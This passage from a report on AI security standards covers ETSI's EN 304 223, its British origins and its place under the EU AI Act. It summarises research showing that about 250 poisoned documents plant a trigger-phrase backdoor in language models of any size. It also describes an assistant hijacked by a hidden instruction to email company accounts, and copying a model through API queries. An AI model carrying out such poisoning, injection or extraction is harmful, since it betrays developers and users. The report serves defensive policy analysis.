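The gap in standards for data remained at the end of Leadbeater's term. In March 2023 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a review, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. It found that general security standards could cover much of what AI needs, but that tracing data and AI components through their life cycles was still largely unaddressed.

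Poisoning also requires less data than many people assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on data containing a planted trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish when the phrase appeared. The number was roughly the same for the smallest and largest models, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data. Developers therefore cannot rely on the volume of clean data to dilute an attack. The experiment tested a fairly harmless backdoor in models much smaller than the leading ones, so it does not show how many documents a more damaging attack on leading models would need.

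Advice on provenance has changed less. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners, including the NCSC, published *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking the origin of data and protecting it with hashes and digital signatures, much as the group had recommended in 2021. These measures suit a company that buys data from a known supplier. Text from the open web often has no supplier to sign it, and a developer who hashes it after collection can detect only changes made after that.

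## ETSI's baseline requirements and their place under the EU AI Act

TC SAI completed ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI in 2025, about two years after Leadbeater stopped chairing ISG SAI, and there is no public evidence that he took part. The European Standard that contains them does not name him, and ETSI (2026) quoted only Scott Cadzow, the chair of TC SAI, when it announced the standard. Leadbeater's connection is indirect. He had argued for common security baselines, and TC CYBER, the committee he chairs, had earlier taken rules for consumer devices through the same process.

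### From a British code to a European Standard

The requirements grew out of British government advice. In 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, issued guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then consulted the public on a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in January 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names both documents as the basis of the standard. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), hundreds of organisations and government departments from more than 20 countries gave feedback on them.

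TC SAI turned the Code into a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, which ETSI completed on 15 April 2025. ETSI put it to Europe's national standards bodies from 8 September to 8 December. It adopted the text on 8 December and published it that month as a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced on 14 January 2026. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

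ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still shows its British origin in its definition of "end-users", which refers to the expectations for developers in "the voluntary Code". Its 25 references include the NCSC guidelines, a later NIST taxonomy of attacks, and documents from Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but no ISG SAI reports or TC SAI's reissued versions of them. The clearest link between ISG SAI and the baseline is the NCSC, which helped to found the group and led its work on training data.

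### What the standard requires

EN 304 223 applies to AI systems meant for real use, including generative AI, and leaves out systems that academics build only for research. It has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
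| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

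Each principle has numbered provisions. Most apply to developers, who create or adapt a model, or system operators, who put it to use. Some apply to data custodians, who control permissions for the data and maintain its integrity. The provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters in the rule on training data.

That rule exists because a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". A developer who uses public data must therefore document how it obtained the data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher reports that someone planted poisoned text on a forum between 3 and 5 March, a developer with such a record can quickly check whether it copied those pages on those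 days. The record doesn't keep the text out, and a developer who finds it in the training set may still have to retrain the model.

The company with the phishing filter would fall outside this rule, because it bought its emails from a supplier. Other provisions would require it to check and clean the data, investigate the supplier, and keep an audit trail that covers its datasets. But the standard only recommends that it record the sources of bought data, and requires developers to release hashes for model components, not for training data. ISG SAI's non-binding 2021 report had described hashes and signatures for the data itself.

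The standard's vocabulary improves on that of the group's early work. It defines data poisoning as adding malicious data to compromise a system's "performance or behaviour", so a supplier could no longer argue that a hidden backdoor doesn't count as poisoning because overall accuracy hasn't dropped.

Another provision requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs to function when it interacts with other systems or data, and to assess the risks of those permissions. An assistant that drafts replies for a person to send doesn't need permission to send them itself, and without that permission it can't follow a hidden instruction to email the company's accounts to a stranger. This directly addresses Leadbeater's worry about an algorithm with access to everything. However, the company decides what the assistant is for, and an assistant meant to search every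 mailbox can have access to every mailbox. ETSI lists indirect prompt injection among the risks in the introduction, but no provision mentions it by name. Developers and operators must instead design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", a duty so broad that it is hard to know when they have met it.

The rule on model access is just as open-ended. A developer that lets outside customers query its model through an API (a connection between programs) must apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI gives the example of limiting the rate of queries, which slows attempts to copy the model. If an attacker needs a million answers and the limit is 1,000 an hour per account, copying the model would take about six weeks with one account but ten hours with 100. The standard doesn't specify a rate, so developers' limits may range from ones that stop an attack to ones that barely delay it.

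The definition of "affected entities" also contains a mistake. It covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, where ETSI may have meant "indirectly affected". Read literally, it excludes someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan. The harm is limited, because the only provision that benefits these entities is a recommendation to support them during a security incident.

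### The precedent in consumer devices

ETSI had already turned one British code of practice into a European Standard. The UK government published that code in 2018 for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and toys. ETSI's TC CYBER committee first made it a Technical Specification and, after it became a European Standard, wrote another specification on how to assess products against it. Leadbeater presented this work in 2020 as the committee's chair.

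| Step | Consumer devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| Technical Specification | TS 103 645, February 2019 | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| European Standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Assessment specification | TS 103 701, August 2021 | TS 104 216 |

The AI text went from specification to standard in eight months, half the time the device text took. The British government supplied the starting point for both, so their resemblance is not evidence that Leadbeater influenced the AI text.

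AI systems are harder to assess than devices. A tester can check the best-known device rule, which forbids makers to ship products with the same default password, by unpacking a few of them, but nobody can try every input that might fool a model. TS 104 216 is meant to guide assessors, but it can't remove that difficulty, which had already delayed ISG SAI's planned document on testing.

Many of the AI provisions are easier to check because they concern the organisation. It must train its staff, keep an inventory of its assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and write and test a recovery plan. Leadbeater prefers a similar approach for devices, certifying manufacturers and their processes.

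### Why EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard

A European Standard gains a particular effect in EU law only at the end of a longer procedure. The Commission described its main steps in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the final checks for the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
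2. A body that accepts the request drafts the standard and puts it to the national standards bodies.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Following the cited standard then gives a company a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

EN 304 223 went through the national standards bodies, but the European Commission did not request it beforehand, and it was not later cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

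The European Commission named CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in its May 2022 draft of the AI Act standardisation request. It dropped ETSI from the December 2022 draft, issued while Leadbeater still chaired ISG SAI. The final decision, C(2023)3215, was addressed to CEN and CENELEC, and according to the Commission both accepted.

Press reports linked the change to the Commission's concern about the influence of large non-European companies in ETSI. Companies can join ETSI and vote directly, but in CEN and CENELEC they work through national bodies. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission had complained that some multinationals held too much voting power in Europe's standards system. The reported concern was about ETSI as a whole, but ISG SAI is unlikely to have eased it, because Huawei's UK arm was among the group's founders.

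Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to ETSI's exclusion. A practical reason to keep ETSI involved was that ISG SAI had by then spent three years on the security problems that the Act covers. But ISG SAI could not have worked on the request, and by the time TC SAI replaced it, the request had gone to the other two bodies.

Leadbeater has apparently made no public statement about the exclusion. His only known remarks on the AI Act are in his July 2022 article, when the latest draft request still included ETSI.

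### ETSI's own account of its position

In May 2025 TC SAI published TR 104 065, a comparison of the AI Act with ETSI's work. ETSI (2025) acknowledged that a standards body cannot simply decide to publish a harmonised standard. Apart from the comparison, TC SAI had not started any work specifically on the text of the Act or in response to the standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was doing that work, and its Working Group 5 was responsible for security.

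ETSI nevertheless wrote that its reports and specifications "may" meet Article 15 of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It pointed to the reissued Mitigation Strategy report, the group's report on hardware, and its newer requirements for AI systems and computing platforms. The claim is generous for the two reports, because they contain no requirements.

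ETSI matched the reissued problem statement, the report on training data and the ontology with Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, and suggested that they could help companies educate their staff. That is a modest role for documents meant to prepare for technical requirements. The EU has since softened the article. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

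ETSI also replied, in effect, to the criticism of its membership. It wrote that its mix of members satisfies the Act's call for broad participation, and that it had recently updated its voting and participation rules for work the Commission requests.

An agreement lets ETSI and JTC 21 experts attend each other's related meetings. ETSI argued that nothing should prevent JTC 21 from citing ETSI specifications, which would bring them into the harmonised standards indirectly. So far this has not worked for security, because JTC 21's draft has no normative references, so a company could comply with it without following any other document, including ETSI's.

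ETSI has claimed more in its publicity than in its analysis. In *A world first*, it wrote that the move to a European Standard brings "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", and that EN 304 223 is positioned to support the Act's security rules. The standard can help a company prepare, but becoming a European Standard did not change its effect under the Act.

### The draft from JTC 21

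CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), could give companies a presumption of conformity on security. JTC 21 wrote it under the Commission's request to support Article 15(5), the Act's paragraph on security. Unlike EN 304 223, the draft has an annex linking it to the Act's requirements.

ETSI's document is organised by the stages of a system's life and assigns duties to developers, operators and data custodians. JTC 21's document follows the Act and covers five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It also has chapters on testing, with acceptance criteria, and on the documents a company must keep. A company that cannot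 reasonably apply a technique may use another if it justifies the choice in writing.

The two texts also define data poisoning differently. In ETSI's EN 304 223 it means tampering with training data, while JTC 21's draft also includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, such as a false document planted for an assistant to look up. Leadbeater complained in 2021 that standards bodies duplicate each other's work on AI security, and a company using both texts would now have to keep track of two meanings of the same term.

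CEN-CENELEC began its enquiry on the draft on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. National bodies comment and vote during the enquiry. Germany's public comment period ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. The standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can skip the final vote on urgent AI standards if the enquiry is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version. If JTC 21 uses this option for prEN 18282, companies will get the standard sooner but may have to work with faults that reviewers have already found.

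One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it was the first standard published in support of the Act, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The standard covers how providers of AI systems manage quality, so it cannot replace a security standard.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

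### What a company gains by following EN 304 223

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can use EN 304 223 as a free and fairly complete list of security tasks, divided between the firm and its customers. The records it keeps will be useful evidence when it has to show that it meets Article 15. Customers can write the standard into their contracts, and the firm should make sure that its outside suppliers follow it. prEN 18282 covers many of the same threats, so little of this work is likely to be wasted.

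The firm does not gain a presumption of conformity by following EN 304 223. If an authority questions its security, the firm has to show that its measures satisfy the Act, and having followed the standard is only part of that argument. The standard does not cover accuracy, which Article 15 also requires, or bias against applicants. It also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Cadzow was less cautious in the announcement, where he said that organisations "can have full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy".

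Makers of high-risk AI systems can also meet the security part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act. A system that meets that law's essential security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, as far as the maker's EU declaration of conformity covers them. ETSI does have a formal role under that law. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that in August 2026 ETSI began the approval process for 17 standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act.
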